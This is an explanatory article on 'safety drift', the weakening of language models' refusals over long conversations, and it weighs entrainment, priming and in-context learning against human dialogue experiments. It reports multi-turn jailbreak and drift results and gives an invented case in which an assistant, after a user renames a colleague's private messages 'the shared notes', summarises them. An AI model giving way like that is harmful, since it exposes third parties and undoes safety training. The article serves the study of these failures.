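# Conversational entrainment and the weakening of refusals in long conversations with language models

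## Weakening refusals in long conversations and the idea of entrainment

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that produce text a piece at a time. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for instructions on building a weapon or on self-harm. The models refuse fairly reliably when such a request opens the conversation, and less reliably when it comes late. A model that refuses a request in its first reply will sometimes answer the same request at turn 20 (a turn is one user message and the reply to it), even though the model itself has not changed. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three openly available models against a persistent simulated user. An automatic judge rated 85% to 100% of the first replies safe, but only 15% to 44% of the replies about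 fifty turns later.

People who talk to each other tend to pick up each other's words and sentence patterns, and often the way of seeing things that comes with the words. Linguists call this well-documented tendency entrainment. Something similar might explain why a language model stops refusing a request during a long conversation. After twenty turns of adopting the user's wording, its responses may also have gradually come to reflect the user's view of the request. But any long conversation contains plenty of shared wording, so its presence alone doesn't show that it weakens refusals.

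### What OpenAI has reported since 2025

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards can be "less reliable in long interactions", and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as an exchange grows. The company published the post on 26 August, after what it called "recent heartbreaking cases". In its example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but much later in the same conversation give an answer that breaks the company's own rules. OpenAI did not say in the post how often this happens.

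Most of the company's numbers since then have been encouraging. In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that the latest models stayed above 95% reliability in long conversations selected because they were especially likely to go wrong. By May 2026, safe responses in long single conversations had improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others, according to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). Those two percentages measure improvement over earlier performance, so they don't show how often the model still failed.

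By contrast, OpenAI reported a decline in August 2026. The system card (the document in which a developer describes a model's testing) for that month's new ChatGPT models, *GPT-5.6* (OpenAI, 2026), includes tests in which a simulated user reacts to the model's replies over an extended conversation. In the self-harm conversations, which OpenAI had made deliberately hard, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages stayed within policy, against 96.7% for the model it replaced, so the share that broke policy roughly tripled. OpenAI saw no such increase when it tried the model on real traffic, and said it would investigate the mismatch. A month later, *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026) described the next model, GPT-6 Astra, as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories". At the end of October, *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reported that ChatGPT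 will be able to end a chat automatically when the chat shows signs that someone is fixating on violence. That safeguard acts on the conversation as a whole and does not need the model to refuse any particular message.

Not all of this bears on the puzzle. The August 2026 score pools every assistant message in a conversation, so it cannot show whether the bad ones come late. The May 2026 work concerns requests that look ordinary by themselves but become worrying because of something the user said earlier. A model would rightly answer such a request at turn 1, so if it also answers at turn 20, it has failed to become more cautious rather than lost the caution it started with, as happens in the puzzle. The two failures may well be related, but progress on one is weak evidence of progress on the other.

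### What a chat model reads at each turn

A chat model keeps no running state of mind between messages. Each time the user writes something, the software hands the model the whole transcript so far with the new message at the end, and the model computes a reply from that. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, write this as

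r_t = M(H_{t−1} ⊕ p_t),  H_t = H_{t−1} ∪ {(p_t, r_t)}

where M is the model, p_t the user's message at turn t, r_t the reply, H_{t−1} the record of all earlier messages and replies, and ⊕ means joining one text to the other. After each turn the new message and the new reply go into the record.

The model M has no subscript t because its weights, the billions of numbers that developers set during training, are the same at turn 20 as at turn 1. Its replies change because the input text changes and, to a small extent, because models usually pick their words partly at random. OpenAI's verb "degrade" can mislead here, because the training stays intact but has less effect on the reply after a certain kind of transcript. In a fresh chat, the refusal is back. Some products do carry some information between chats. ChatGPT, for instance, can now carry short "safety summaries" from one conversation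 into another, as OpenAI explains, but these too reach the model as text.

The formula also adds r_t to the history, so the model's earlier replies become part of its input, much like the user's messages. If the model refused at turn 1 and made a concession at turn 8, both replies are still in the transcript at turn 20. Which has more influence on the next reply is an empirical question, and much of the research on long conversations addresses it.

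Refusing is a trained behaviour. Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with support instead. Such training makes a refusal highly probable in certain situations but does not guarantee it. Salmani and Lewis point out that most safety training uses short examples with a single harmful prompt, so a transcript of forty messages differs from what the model was trained on. Companies also use classifiers, separate programs that block bad output. Developers often switch these off for testing, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6, to see what the model does without them.

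Researchers then have to decide whether each reply was a refusal. Salmani and Lewis ran 2,500 long conversations for every pairing of a model with a harmful request, too many to read by hand, so they used Llama Guard 4, a classifier from Meta that labels each reply safe or unsafe. OpenAI has language models grade its multi-turn benchmark conversations. An automatic judge is consistent and cheap, but its errors may not be spread evenly over a conversation. Half-refusals and vague medical advice are hard to classify, and Salmani and Lewis warn that a judge scoring the full conversation may be influenced by the hostile material in it. Part of a measured decline in refusals could therefore come from the judge becoming less accurate.

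### Safety drift and its neighbours

Safety drift is a decline during a conversation in how reliably a model refuses requests that it would refuse at the start. A model can refuse a request at first and answer it later without any drift. If it refuses the request 90% of the time at every turn, a user who asks twenty times still has about an 88% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.9^20), even though the refusal rate never fell.

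The same arithmetic applies to some published scores. The multi-turn jailbreak test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) counts the model as successful at a budget of n attacks only if it avoids unsafe help in all n of them. This is a sensible measure of security, but the score will drop as n grows even if the model is equally likely to fail on every attack.

OpenAI runs that test separately from one with a fixed set of adversarial prompts, which is a useful separation. A single-prompt jailbreak is one message designed to get past a model's refusals, and it needs no earlier conversation. A multi-turn jailbreak is a series of messages that leads the model to give a harmful answer when a single direct request would not. Drift can also occur without carefully designed prompts. The simulated user in Salmani and Lewis's trials persistently pursued a harmful goal without using coded text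 or an invented persona.

Forgetting instructions is another matter again. Tell a model at turn 1 to answer in French, and by turn 30 it may have slipped back into English, because the instruction is one sentence in a transcript that has filled up with other things. A refusal usually has no such sentence behind it. It comes from the weights, which are just as present at turn 30. (Developers do also write rules into the hidden text that opens a conversation, and those can fade like any other instruction.)

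Sycophancy is the tendency of models to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. It can appear in a first reply and on a harmless topic, such as the quality of the user's poetry. OpenAI lists sycophancy as one area of work and discusses long conversations under another heading. Sycophancy or uneven attention to long texts could still be a cause of drift. Salmani and Lewis name both uneven attention and accommodation to the user's position as possible contributors to the decline they measured, but they say their experiments do not isolate either one.

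### Entrainment, priming and the "shared notes"

Entrainment is the tendency of conversation partners to converge in wording, grammar and framing. For example, if one person starts with "sofa" and the other with "couch", both may end up saying "couch". Many papers call this linguistic alignment, which can be confusing in this field because "alignment" also means safety training.

Priming makes people more likely to use a word, structure or idea they have recently encountered, whoever produced it. Someone who has just read "couch" in a furniture advertisement is a little more likely to say "couch" at dinner, even if nobody at the table has used the word.

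Priming may be one cause of entrainment. Among people it is probably not the only one, since speakers also settle on a name for something with a particular partner in mind. Priming and entrainment are harder to distinguish in a language model, because the partner's words and words from other sources, such as an advertisement, arrive in the same stream of text.

In an invented example, Maya works with an office assistant that can open files on her employer's drive, including an export of private messages that her colleague Tom wrote to a friend. At turn 1 she asks for a summary of Tom's private messages. The assistant declines and suggests that she ask Tom. Maya moves on to planning a team meeting, but from then on she calls the file "the shared notes". At turn 6 the assistant drafts an agenda with ten minutes for "the shared notes". At turn 13 it recommends that everyone read them in advance,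 saying that they belong to the team. At turn 20 Maya asks for a summary of the shared notes, and the assistant writes one.

The assistant adopted a word at turn 6, adopted a framing (the file as team property) at turn 13, and complied at turn 20, but any of these could have happened without the others. An assistant that writes "the shared notes, as you call them, are still Tom's private messages" has used Maya's phrase without conceding anything. People often do this just to make themselves understood. An assistant could also adopt the framing without the phrase, by speaking of "the team's file". It could accept that the file belongs to the team and still decline to summarise it because the contents are personal. And it could comply without any convergence, if Maya had asked for "Tom's private messages" ten times in those words and got them on the tenth.

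The summary at turn 20 does not yet count as safety drift, which concerns requests the model would have refused at the start. Probably no model would refuse "Summarise the shared notes" as the first message of a chat. Perhaps the new name hid what the file was. To find out, one could copy the conversation up to the end of turn 19 and have Maya ask again for "Tom's private messages". If the assistant declines, the euphemism misled it and its refusals are about as strong as before. If it complies more often than it would at turn 1, its refusals have weakened.

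Convergence in wording or framing may cause later compliance or only accompany it. The second is a serious possibility because other things also increase as a conversation gets longer. In Salmani and Lewis's trials, the turn count and the accumulated user messages and assistant replies all grew together. They did find a hint that history matters. As the conversations went on, the classifier tended to rate the simulated user's messages as safer, while the assistant's replies kept getting worse, which is hard to explain if the model responds only to the latest message. They are cautious about this result, since a message can look innocent to a classifier and still pursue the same goal. Even at face value, the result doesn't show whether shared wording is the part of the history that matters.

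A model, unlike a person, can go through the same conversation again with one thing changed. Let H be Maya's transcript up to turn 19, and let H′ be a copy in which an experimenter has edited the assistant's side so that it never says "the shared notes". Put the same final request q after both, generate many replies to each, and compare:

Δ = P(refuse | H′, q) − P(refuse | H, q)

If Δ is clearly above zero, the adopted wording helped bring about the compliance; if it is close to zero, the wording had little or no effect. A separate edit tests framing by deleting the remark at turn 13 about the file belonging to the team while keeping the phrase unchanged.

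The choice of replacement words can itself affect refusals. Suppose the experimenter replaces "the shared notes" with "Tom's private messages" in the assistant's turns, and refusals recover. The edit has removed a shared phrase, but it has also put the word "private" back into the transcript several times, and that reminder might explain the recovery. A third version with a neutral label, such as "the March file", helps to separate the two effects. If refusals recover with "Tom's private messages" but stay low with "the March file", the recovery came from the reminder rather than from breaking up the shared wording.

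## Experiments on how human speakers converge in wording and framing

Some psychologists who study entrainment give many pairs of people the same task and record which words each pair settles on. Others replace one of the two speakers with an actor who follows a script. They use these methods because they can't rerun a human conversation from an earlier turn with one phrase changed, since the speakers would remember the first run.

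### Mazes, shoes and odd shapes

Garrod and Anderson (1987), in *Saying what you mean in dialogue*, had pairs of Glasgow students play a computer maze game from separate rooms. Each player moved a marker through the maze without seeing the other's. Gates blocked some paths, and a blocked player could shift the gates only by guiding the partner onto a square that was not marked on the partner's screen. So the players spent much of the game telling each other where they were. Twenty-nine pairs played 56 games and produced 1,396 position descriptions.

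The students described positions in four ways. Some gave a route from a corner ("go two along and two up"), some used coordinates ("I'm at C 4"), some named a row or column and a place on it, and others picked out a shape in the maze, such as a rectangle, and one of its corners. Among the 20 pairs that Garrod and Anderson could compare across two games, both players favoured the same method in 10 pairs in the first game and 19 in the second. Chance would have produced about six such pairs in the second game.

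Hardly any of this was planned. The players openly discussed how to describe the maze in only 15 of the games, usually after they had already run into trouble, and the method they agreed on matched just 59% of their later descriptions in that game. Garrod and Anderson proposed a simpler rule, output/input co-ordination, in which a speaker bases the next utterance on whatever interpretation made sense of the partner's last one. Following the rule takes little effort because neither speaker has to keep separate track of what the other knows.

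If both players always copied each other's way of describing things, a pair could never improve on its first method. Garrod and Anderson found that one player often led and the other followed. In one pair, the leader began using "row" for vertical lines, although the partner had used it for horizontal ones. The partner accepted this change and then the leader's switch to bare pairs of numbers, which both players used for their remaining 54 descriptions.

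Two players could use the same words and still mean different things. In a five-by-five grid, the middle square is "C 3" whichever corner the counting starts from, so both players could correctly call it "C 3" while counting from different corners. They would notice the mismatch only when they came to another square. The same could happen when Maya's assistant writes "the shared notes", because a reader can't tell from the phrase alone what the assistant takes the file to be.

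Brennan and Clark (1996), in *Conceptual pacts and lexical choice in conversation*, studied the names people settle on for objects. They had one person describe picture cards so that a partner could put a matching set in order. When the cards showed several shoes, the describer had to use a more specific name, such as "loafer". Later the pair got a set with only one shoe in it, and many describers kept saying "loafer" even though "shoe" would have been enough. They were more likely to keep it the more often they had used it, and more likely with the same partner than with a new one.

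Brennan and Clark concluded that the pair had formed a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement between two particular speakers about what to call something and how to see it. The change of partner is the important evidence, because a speaker who kept using a word merely because they had used it recently should have done so with any listener.

Listeners seem to expect speakers to keep these pacts, at least to some extent. In *When conceptual pacts are broken* (2003), Metzing and Brennan had people pick out objects as a speaker named them. Listeners were slow to find an object when the speaker who had established its name suddenly used a different one, but they were not slowed in the same way when a newcomer used the different name. However, Barr and Keysar found in *Anchoring comprehension in linguistic precedents* (2002) that listeners relied on an established name even when the speaker had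 not been there to establish it. Ibarra and Tanenhaus write in *The Flexibility of Conceptual Pacts* (2016) that how far a pact is specific to one partner has remained one of the main questions in this literature. They stress that people revise an agreed name when they come to see the object in a new way.

Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of task in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*. Participants took turns describing tangrams, vaguely human-looking figures built from simple geometric pieces, over 50 rounds with the same partner. Between human partners, the average description shrank from 20 words to 6, and accuracy rose from 81% to 93%. Word overlap between a pair's consecutive descriptions of the same figure rose from about 0.23 to 0.43. This measure divides the number of different words the two descriptions share by the number of different words in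 the two combined.

As descriptions got shorter, the number of repeated words fell by about half, but their share of the description rose. Two 20-word descriptions with an overlap of 0.23 have seven or eight words in common, while two 6-word descriptions with an overlap of 0.43 have three or four. People kept the few words that worked and dropped the rest. They also repeated more of a description when it had led the partner to the right figure than when it had not. Mere exposure can't easily explain this difference, because a failed description is just as recent as a successful one.

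### How strongly people repeat grammar

Automatic influence is hard to detect in speakers' choice of words, because people have good reasons to reuse words. It is easier to detect in grammar, because few speakers care, or even notice, whether they say "the girl gave the boy the book" or "the girl gave the book to the boy". In *Syntactic persistence in language production* (1986), the American psychologist Kathryn Bock used such pairs, asking participants to repeat a sentence aloud and then describe an unrelated picture. They tended to reuse the grammar of the sentence they had just repeated, generally without being aware of it. Psychologists call this syntactic or structural priming.

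In *Syntactic co-ordination in dialogue*, Branigan, Pickering and Cleland (2000) tested the same choice in something closer to a conversation, whereas Bock's participants were not talking to anyone. Twenty-four people each took turns with a partner, on the other side of a screen, to describe cards and find the matching ones. The partner worked for the experimenters and read from a script. Just before the participant described each test card, the partner described another card in one of the two forms, either with "to" ("the cowboy offering the banana to the burglar") or with the burglar named straight after the verb.

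When both cards required the same verb, participants used the "to" form 86% of the time after hearing it and 31% of the time after hearing the other form, a gap of 55 percentage points. When the verbs differed, the figures were 65% and 39%, a gap of 26 points. The extra effect of repeating the verb is called the lexical boost. The average effect in earlier experiments on single speakers, including Bock's, was 12 points. The effect with different verbs is better evidence that grammar itself carries over, because the two descriptions share no people, objects or verb.

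Those gaps are unusually large. Mahowald, James and colleagues (2016), in *A meta-analysis of syntactic priming in language production*, pooled 73 journal articles with more than 5,000 participants. They measured the effect as a log odds ratio:

log OR = log[p / (1 − p)] − log[q / (1 − q)]

In their worked example, p is the share of people who use a structure after hearing it and q is the share who use it after hearing the alternative. The average odds ratio was 1.67 when the two sentences shared no important words and 3.26 when they did. If people used a structure half the time after hearing the alternative, these ratios mean they would use it about 63% or 77% of the time after hearing the structure itself. The percentages from Branigan and colleagues give odds ratios of roughly 2.9 and 14 by the same formula.

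Their design probably explains part of the difference. The scripted sentence always came immediately before the participant's turn, the verb was printed on the card, and the participant could say nothing else except "Please repeat". These conditions are good for testing whether priming between speakers exists, but not for estimating how much of it occurs in ordinary conversation.

Mahowald and colleagues also checked how reliable the literature is. Studies that tested only whether priming happens had an estimated statistical power of 82%, meaning that they would usually detect a real effect, and showed no sign of serious manipulation of results. Studies that tested what makes priming stronger or weaker had an average power of 53%. A single experiment on whether priming depends on, for example, the speaker's memory is therefore weak evidence, and many of the arguments between theories rely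 on such experiments.

### Why people converge

Pickering and Garrod (2004), in *Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue*, proposed an explanation they called interactive alignment. In their account, people use the same mental representations to understand and produce language, so hearing a word or structure makes it easier to use. Convergence at one level then encourages convergence at the next. Two people who share words become more likely to share grammar, and eventually they share a "situation model", a mental picture of what they are talking about. In this account, the process is automatic and doesn't require either person to work out what the other thinks.

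If shared wording can lead to shared understanding in this way, an assistant that starts by borrowing the user's phrase might end up seeing the request as the user does. The experiments support the early steps of this process better than the last one. The lexical boost shows that sharing a word strengthens the tendency to share a sentence structure, much as the theory predicts. But in the maze game, the players' descriptions and mental models developed together, so the results can't establish that the shared wording made the models align. The "C 3" problem also shows that players can use the same words well before they share a mental model.

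In *Putting the interaction back into dialogue*, the conversation analyst Emanuel Schegloff made a more basic objection, that Pickering and Garrod had left actual interaction out of their idea of dialogue. People in conversation answer questions, turn down invitations and correct misunderstandings. In his view, the mechanisms of speaking and understanding make sense only in relation to such practices.

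Herbert Clark and his colleagues, including Brennan, attribute convergence to agreement between partners, whereas Pickering and Garrod attribute it to automatic priming. In their view, people choose a name because they believe this particular listener will recognise it, given what the two have already established. This explains why speakers keep "loafer" with an old partner and drop it with a new one, and why they abandon descriptions that failed. It also requires much more mental work than priming, since each speaker has to keep track of the common ground they share with each partner.

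Howard Giles, a social psychologist, had meanwhile begun studying convergence through accents. His communication accommodation theory, which he began to develop in the 1970s, holds that people converge for social reasons. They speak more like those whose approval they want and less like those they want to keep at a distance. In *The language of intergroup distinctiveness* (1977), Bourhis and Giles had an English speaker with an upper-class accent question the value of Welsh in front of people who were learning the language because it mattered to their identity. Many of them answered in a stronger Welsh accent than before, whereas simple priming would have moved them towards the speaker's accent.

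Status also affects how much speakers converge. In *Echoes of Power*, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Lee and colleagues (2012) studied small grammatical words, such as articles and pronouns, in arguments before the US Supreme Court and discussions among Wikipedia editors. People with less power echoed more powerful people's use of these words more than the reverse.

Error-driven learning gives a fourth account, with the most precise predictions. In *Becoming syntactic*, Chang, Dell and Bock (2006) built a computer model that learned grammar by predicting the next word and adjusting itself whenever it was wrong. The model kept learning after it had learned the language, so each new sentence changed it slightly, and these changes produced priming. On this view, priming in adults is a by-product of the process by which children learn to talk.

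A toy calculation shows how such learning works. Let p be the probability that a listener gives to the "to" form, and let x be 1 if the next sentence has that form and 0 if it does not. After the sentence, the listener moves part of the way towards what happened:

p_new = p + η(x − p)

Here η sets how fast the listener learns. If η = 0.1 and the listener expects the "to" form 10% of the time, hearing that form raises p from 0.10 to 0.19. Hearing the expected form lowers p from 0.10 to 0.09, a change one-ninth as large. A surprising sentence should therefore prime more than an unsurprising one.

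Psychologists have found an inverse frequency effect in people, which *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026) defines as the tendency of less preferred structures to prime more strongly than preferred ones. In Bock's 1986 experiments, passive sentences, which people used much less often than active ones, primed further passives, while active sentences had no detectable effect. Jaeger and Snider (2013), in *Alignment as a consequence of expectation adaptation*, found that the effect depends on how surprising a structure is, given both a person's long-term experience and the last few sentences.

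The learning account also fits how long priming lasts. In *The Persistence of Structural Priming*, Bock and Griffin (2000) compared it with the idea that priming is a brief activation, which should fade once other sentences intervene. They found that priming survived ten intervening sentences. People with amnesia also show priming, although they remember the priming sentences poorly. The lexical boost disappears quickly, so it probably depends on memory of the actual words. Children, who have heard less language and so should learn more from each sentence, show a large priming effect. In *A meta-analysis of syntactic priming experiments in children*, Kumarage, Donnelly and Kidd (2024) estimated that priming raises the use of a structure from 50% to 81%. Their estimate includes studies in which the sentences shared words, so it isn't strictly comparable with the adult figure of 63%.

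More than one of these accounts can be true. A speaker could learn a little from every sentence, choose words for a particular listener, and still speak with a stronger Welsh accent when annoyed. Experimenters can distinguish the explanations by changing the partner or the social stakes while keeping the earlier words the same. The results of such experiments rule out priming as the only explanation for names and accents. Priming and learning explain more of how people use grammar, which speakers have less reason to care about.

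### Convergence in ordinary talk

Everyday conversation often doesn't reward consistency the way laboratory tasks do. In *Divergence in dialogue*, Healey, Purver and Howes (2014) analysed two large collections of unscripted everyday conversation. After accounting for repeated words, they found that people reused each other's grammatical constructions less often than chance would predict. They accept that priming exists but argue that the need to respond outweighs it, since a good reply to "Have you eaten?" moves the conversation along and seldom has the same structure as the question.

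Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, found the opposite in 650 American telephone calls. They split each call in half and checked whether a grammatical rule that one speaker used in the second half had occurred in the other speaker's first half. For comparison, they looked for the same rule in the first half of an unrelated call. For a rule of average frequency, the odds of finding it were about 1.26 times as high in the same call as in the unrelated one (the exponential of their estimate, 0.228). They too removed cases in which the words were identical.

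The effect was weaker for common rules. Kandra and colleagues suspect that this happened because they recorded only whether a rule occurred, not how often, rather than because of the inverse frequency effect. A more serious worry is that two people on the same call are discussing the same subject, and Kandra and colleagues say it is unclear whether subject matter affects grammar. If it does, some of the similarity in the telephone calls would have arisen even if neither caller influenced the other.

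The two studies differ in the kind of talk they used and how they defined chance, so both could be right. Over a ten-minute call, a speaker might slowly drift towards the other's habits while still answering each remark with a differently built sentence. But neither result supports the idea that grammar converges strongly and automatically whenever people talk. The safe conclusion is that priming is real but modest, and that speakers' goals easily outweigh it.

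People's beliefs about their partner can also change how much they converge. In *The role of beliefs in lexical alignment*, Branigan, Pickering and colleagues (2011) had participants take turns naming pictures with an unseen partner, which was actually a scripted program. The program sometimes used an unusual name, such as "seat" for a bench. Participants were more likely to copy the name if they thought their partner was a computer, and more likely still if they thought the computer was primitive, presumably because they doubted it would understand anything else. Brennan (1996), in *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog*, noted that people often adopt a computer system's terms, but that this process only partly resembles entrainment between people.

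People and computers do not always end up sharing more words than two people do. In the tangram game of Jones and colleagues, pairs of a human and a language model reached an overlap of only 0.3, against 0.43 for two humans, even though 83% of the participants paired with a model realised it was one. The people in these mixed pairs often proposed short names that the model did not take up, and convergence depends on the model copying the person as well as the person copying the model.

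The experiments on beliefs about computers also show that speakers can converge without liking, trusting or agreeing with their partner. Someone who calls a bench a "seat" to help a basic computer understand them has not been persuaded that it is a seat. Speakers converged more with a partner they believed was a computer than with one they believed was human.

### Does sharing words make people agree?

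Entrainment can explain a weakened refusal only if shared wording makes agreement or compliance more likely. Most of the experiments above did not test this. In the maze game, for example, neither player wanted anything that the other was unwilling to give. The evidence has to come from research on mimicry, negotiation and persuasion, where it is much patchier.

*Mimicry for Money* (van Baaren, Holland and colleagues, 2003) reports the most quoted experiment, which took place in a Dutch restaurant. A waitress received larger tips when she repeated customers' orders in their own words than when she acknowledged them in other words. Repeating an order also assures customers that the kitchen will get it right, so they may have tipped more for good service rather than for the mimicry.

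In *Digital Chameleons* (2005), Bailenson and Yee had a computer-animated speaker argue for a campus rule to students wearing virtual-reality headsets. The students found the speaker more persuasive when it copied their own head movements after a four-second delay than when it replayed someone else's. Later work has made such effects look fragile. In *Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations* (2016), Hale and Hamilton first found, with 50 participants, that people felt more rapport with animated figures that copied them. When they repeated the test with 40 new participants and a preregistered plan, copying had no effect on rapport or trust. They didn't measure persuasion, so their study doesn't directly overturn the 2005 result, but it weakens the usual explanation that copying persuades people by building rapport and trust.

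The restaurant and headset experiments also involve influence in the opposite direction. In both, the party who wants something copies the other person, who then gives way. In a long chat with a language model, the worry is that the assistant copies the user and then gives way itself. Even a perfectly reliable mimicry effect would be little evidence about that case. It would suggest instead that an assistant which echoes its users might be good at persuading them.

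Studies of negotiation avoid this problem because they measure how far both sides match each other. Researchers usually count function words, such as "the", "of" and "we", and call the score linguistic style matching. *Linguistic Style Matching and Negotiation Outcome* (Taylor and Thomas, 2008) compared nine real hostage negotiations and found more matching in those that ended well. The sample is small, and a negotiation that is going well may produce matching instead of the other way round. *Language Style Matching, Engagement, and Impasse in Negotiations* (Ireland and Henderson, 2014) found that pairs who matched more in experimental bargaining were more likely to end in deadlock. This may be because matching shows how closely two people are attending to each other, and people also attend closely to opponents.

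The Supreme Court data of Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues fit that reading. Lawyers echoed the justices who later voted against them more than they echoed those who voted for them. They had the most to gain from pleasing a hostile justice, and using the justice's function words, such as articles and prepositions, did not mean they accepted the justice's view of the case.

Online arguments provide a more direct test because some people announce when they have changed their minds. In *Winning Arguments*, Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) studied a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. They compared successful replies with similar but unsuccessful replies to the same post. The successful replies shared more function words with the original post but fewer content words, the nouns and verbs that carry its subject matter. Introducing words, and presumably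 ideas, that the person had not used apparently helped to change their mind. This is evidence against a simple rule that more shared vocabulary means more agreement, though here too the persuader was the one doing the matching.

The closest human parallel to the assistant's position comes from research on "saying is believing", in which speakers adapt what they say to their audience and their own views then change. Higgins and Rholes (1978) gave students an ambiguous description of a man and asked them to write about him for a reader who either liked or disliked him. The students slanted their accounts to suit the reader, and their own memories and opinions of the man later shifted toward what they had written. Students who expected to write an account but never did showed no such shift.

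But adapting the words was not enough to produce the shift. Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll (2005), in *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory*, found that speakers who slanted their accounts to suit an audience kept their own view if they did not see that audience as a trustworthy judge. The students in such experiments also changed their evaluations, for example by calling the same behaviour "confident" or "conceited", rather than just picking up a name. In Maya's story, the assistant's remark at turn 13 that the file belongs to the team is a closer match than its first use of her phrase at turn 6.

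A label can also change people's answers when they have not discussed the topic or adopted anyone else's vocabulary. Since the 1980s, the US General Social Survey has asked some respondents whether the country spends too little on "welfare" and others whether it spends too little on "assistance to the poor". Far more say "too little" when asked about assistance to the poor. Not all framing effects are as reliable. Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported in 2011 that readers favoured harsher policing when a text described crime as a beast than when it described crime as a virus, but Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) found no such effect of metaphor in follow-up experiments.

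The evidence that shared wording makes people more likely to comply is weak overall. The best-supported effects come from evaluative descriptions and loaded labels. Results for shared vocabulary or grammar alone are small, correlational, or contradictory, and some are the opposite of what was expected. Experiments in which a small request makes a larger one more acceptable concern earlier compliance, not earlier wording. These findings are not enough to support the claim that an assistant's refusals weaken because it has entrained to the user.

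### What a system without social aims could share with people

Few psychologists now doubt that people reuse grammatical structures they have recently encountered, or that partners who repeatedly refer to the same things settle on common names. Psychologists still disagree about whether speakers associate those names with a particular partner, how much grammar converges outside the laboratory, and whether converging on words helps bring about agreement. Applying these findings to language models requires knowing which of them depend on being human.

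Accommodation depends on wanting approval or distance. A language model has no obvious counterpart to a Welsh learner's pride, but it may have acquired some of the behaviour through training. Developers train models on human judgements of which replies are better, and Jones and colleagues point out that this feedback could favour replies in the user's own terms. If so, a model might converge as a person eager to please does, but because of its training and not because of any such motive or the conversation itself.

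Conceptual pacts are harder to attribute to models, because a person who forms one keeps track of who agreed to what. The transcript a model receives does mark which words came from the user and which from the assistant. Experimenters could test whether a model uses this information as a human partner does by following Brennan and Clark's method of changing the partner and keeping the earlier names.

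Priming is the least demanding explanation because it requires only that processing a word or structure makes a system more likely to produce it again. A program that predicts text from earlier text is a natural candidate. The human time course does not carry over, though. People forget exact words within a few sentences, and the lexical boost fades with them, whereas a model still has access to the exact wording of turn 1 at turn 20. Kandra and colleagues suggest that an effect that is short-term in people could therefore last through an entire conversation in a model.

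Error-driven learning causes changes in a person that outlast the conversation. A chat model cannot learn in that sense because its weights are fixed during a conversation. It could still behave as if it were learning if its predictions shifted more after a surprising passage in the transcript than after an expected one. The inverse frequency effect would be a sign of this, and researchers have begun to look for it in models.

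The reaction to loaded labels may transfer most easily to language models, since the survey respondents did not need a relationship with the interviewer or any memory of an earlier exchange to show it. A euphemism such as Maya's "shared notes" could affect a model in the same way.

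## The competing explanations and what each predicts

By turn 20 of a long chat, the transcript may contain a loaded label, dozens of repeated phrases, a few concessions by the assistant and several attempts at the same request. Each of these could explain why refusals weaken. The explanations partly overlap, but they rest on different premises and lead to different predictions, which experimenters can test.

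### Entrainment

The entrainment explanation has four steps:

1. During the conversation, the model adopts the user's terms.
2. The terms carry a framing. "The shared notes", for instance, implies that the file belongs to everyone.
3. Under that framing, the request looks ordinary.
4. Models answer ordinary requests, so refusals weaken.

The step from terms to framing is the most doubtful, because an assistant can write "the shared notes" just so Maya knows which file it means.

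The framing also has to last. If Maya finally asks for "Tom's private messages", her words contradict the friendly label, so the request will look ordinary only if the model still treats the file as team property.

### Priming

Priming makes recently used words and forms more probable, whoever produced them, and it requires no framing. A long and helpful conversation is full of the forms assistants use to give answers, such as "Here is a summary", and it usually contains much of the vocabulary an answer would need. Refusals weaken because their opening words become less probable as the opening words of an answer become more probable.

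Language models show an effect of this kind, which *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) named contextual entrainment. A token (a word or part of a word) that has already appeared in the prompt becomes more probable, even if it is random. In an example from *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026), an irrelevant earlier fact makes "Tokyo" more probable as the answer to a question whose correct answer is Beijing. Despite its name, contextual entrainment belongs with priming, because it doesn't require a conversation partner.

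It is less clear that priming could turn a refusal into an answer. "I can't summarise the shared notes" repeats Maya's phrase as well as a summary would, so making the phrase more probable doesn't by itself favour the summary. Priming could explain the change only if the conversation primes the forms of answering more than the forms of refusing.

### In-context learning

In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by material in its context, with no change to its weights. Applied to refusals, the argument is:

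1. A chat model continues a transcript in whatever way its training has made probable.
2. Earlier exchanges are evidence about what the assistant in this transcript does.
3. If that assistant has already given way on several doubtful requests, it will probably give way on the next one, so refusals weaken.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, describe the second step mathematically. Their example is a list that pairs Albert Einstein with "German" and Mahatma Gandhi with "Indian". When the list continues with Marie Curie, GPT-3 supplies "Polish" without being told that the task is to name nationalities.

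Xie and colleagues trace this ability to training. Most documents stick to a subject, so a model predicts the next word better if it can infer what kind of document the text comes from. The paper calls the hidden subject or pattern a latent concept. It proves that a model that has learned its training text perfectly will identify the concept behind a set of examples if there are enough of them and the concept differs enough from the alternatives. The proof covers only simple artificial languages.

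For refusals, let A be the hypothesis that the assistant in the transcript answers requests of a certain harmful kind, and R the hypothesis that it refuses them. Let d_1, …, d_n be the exchanges so far. Bayes' rule then gives

log [P(A | d_1…d_n) / P(R | d_1…d_n)] = log [P(A) / P(R)] + Σ_i log [P(d_i | d_1…d_{i−1}, A) / P(d_i | d_1…d_{i−1}, R)]

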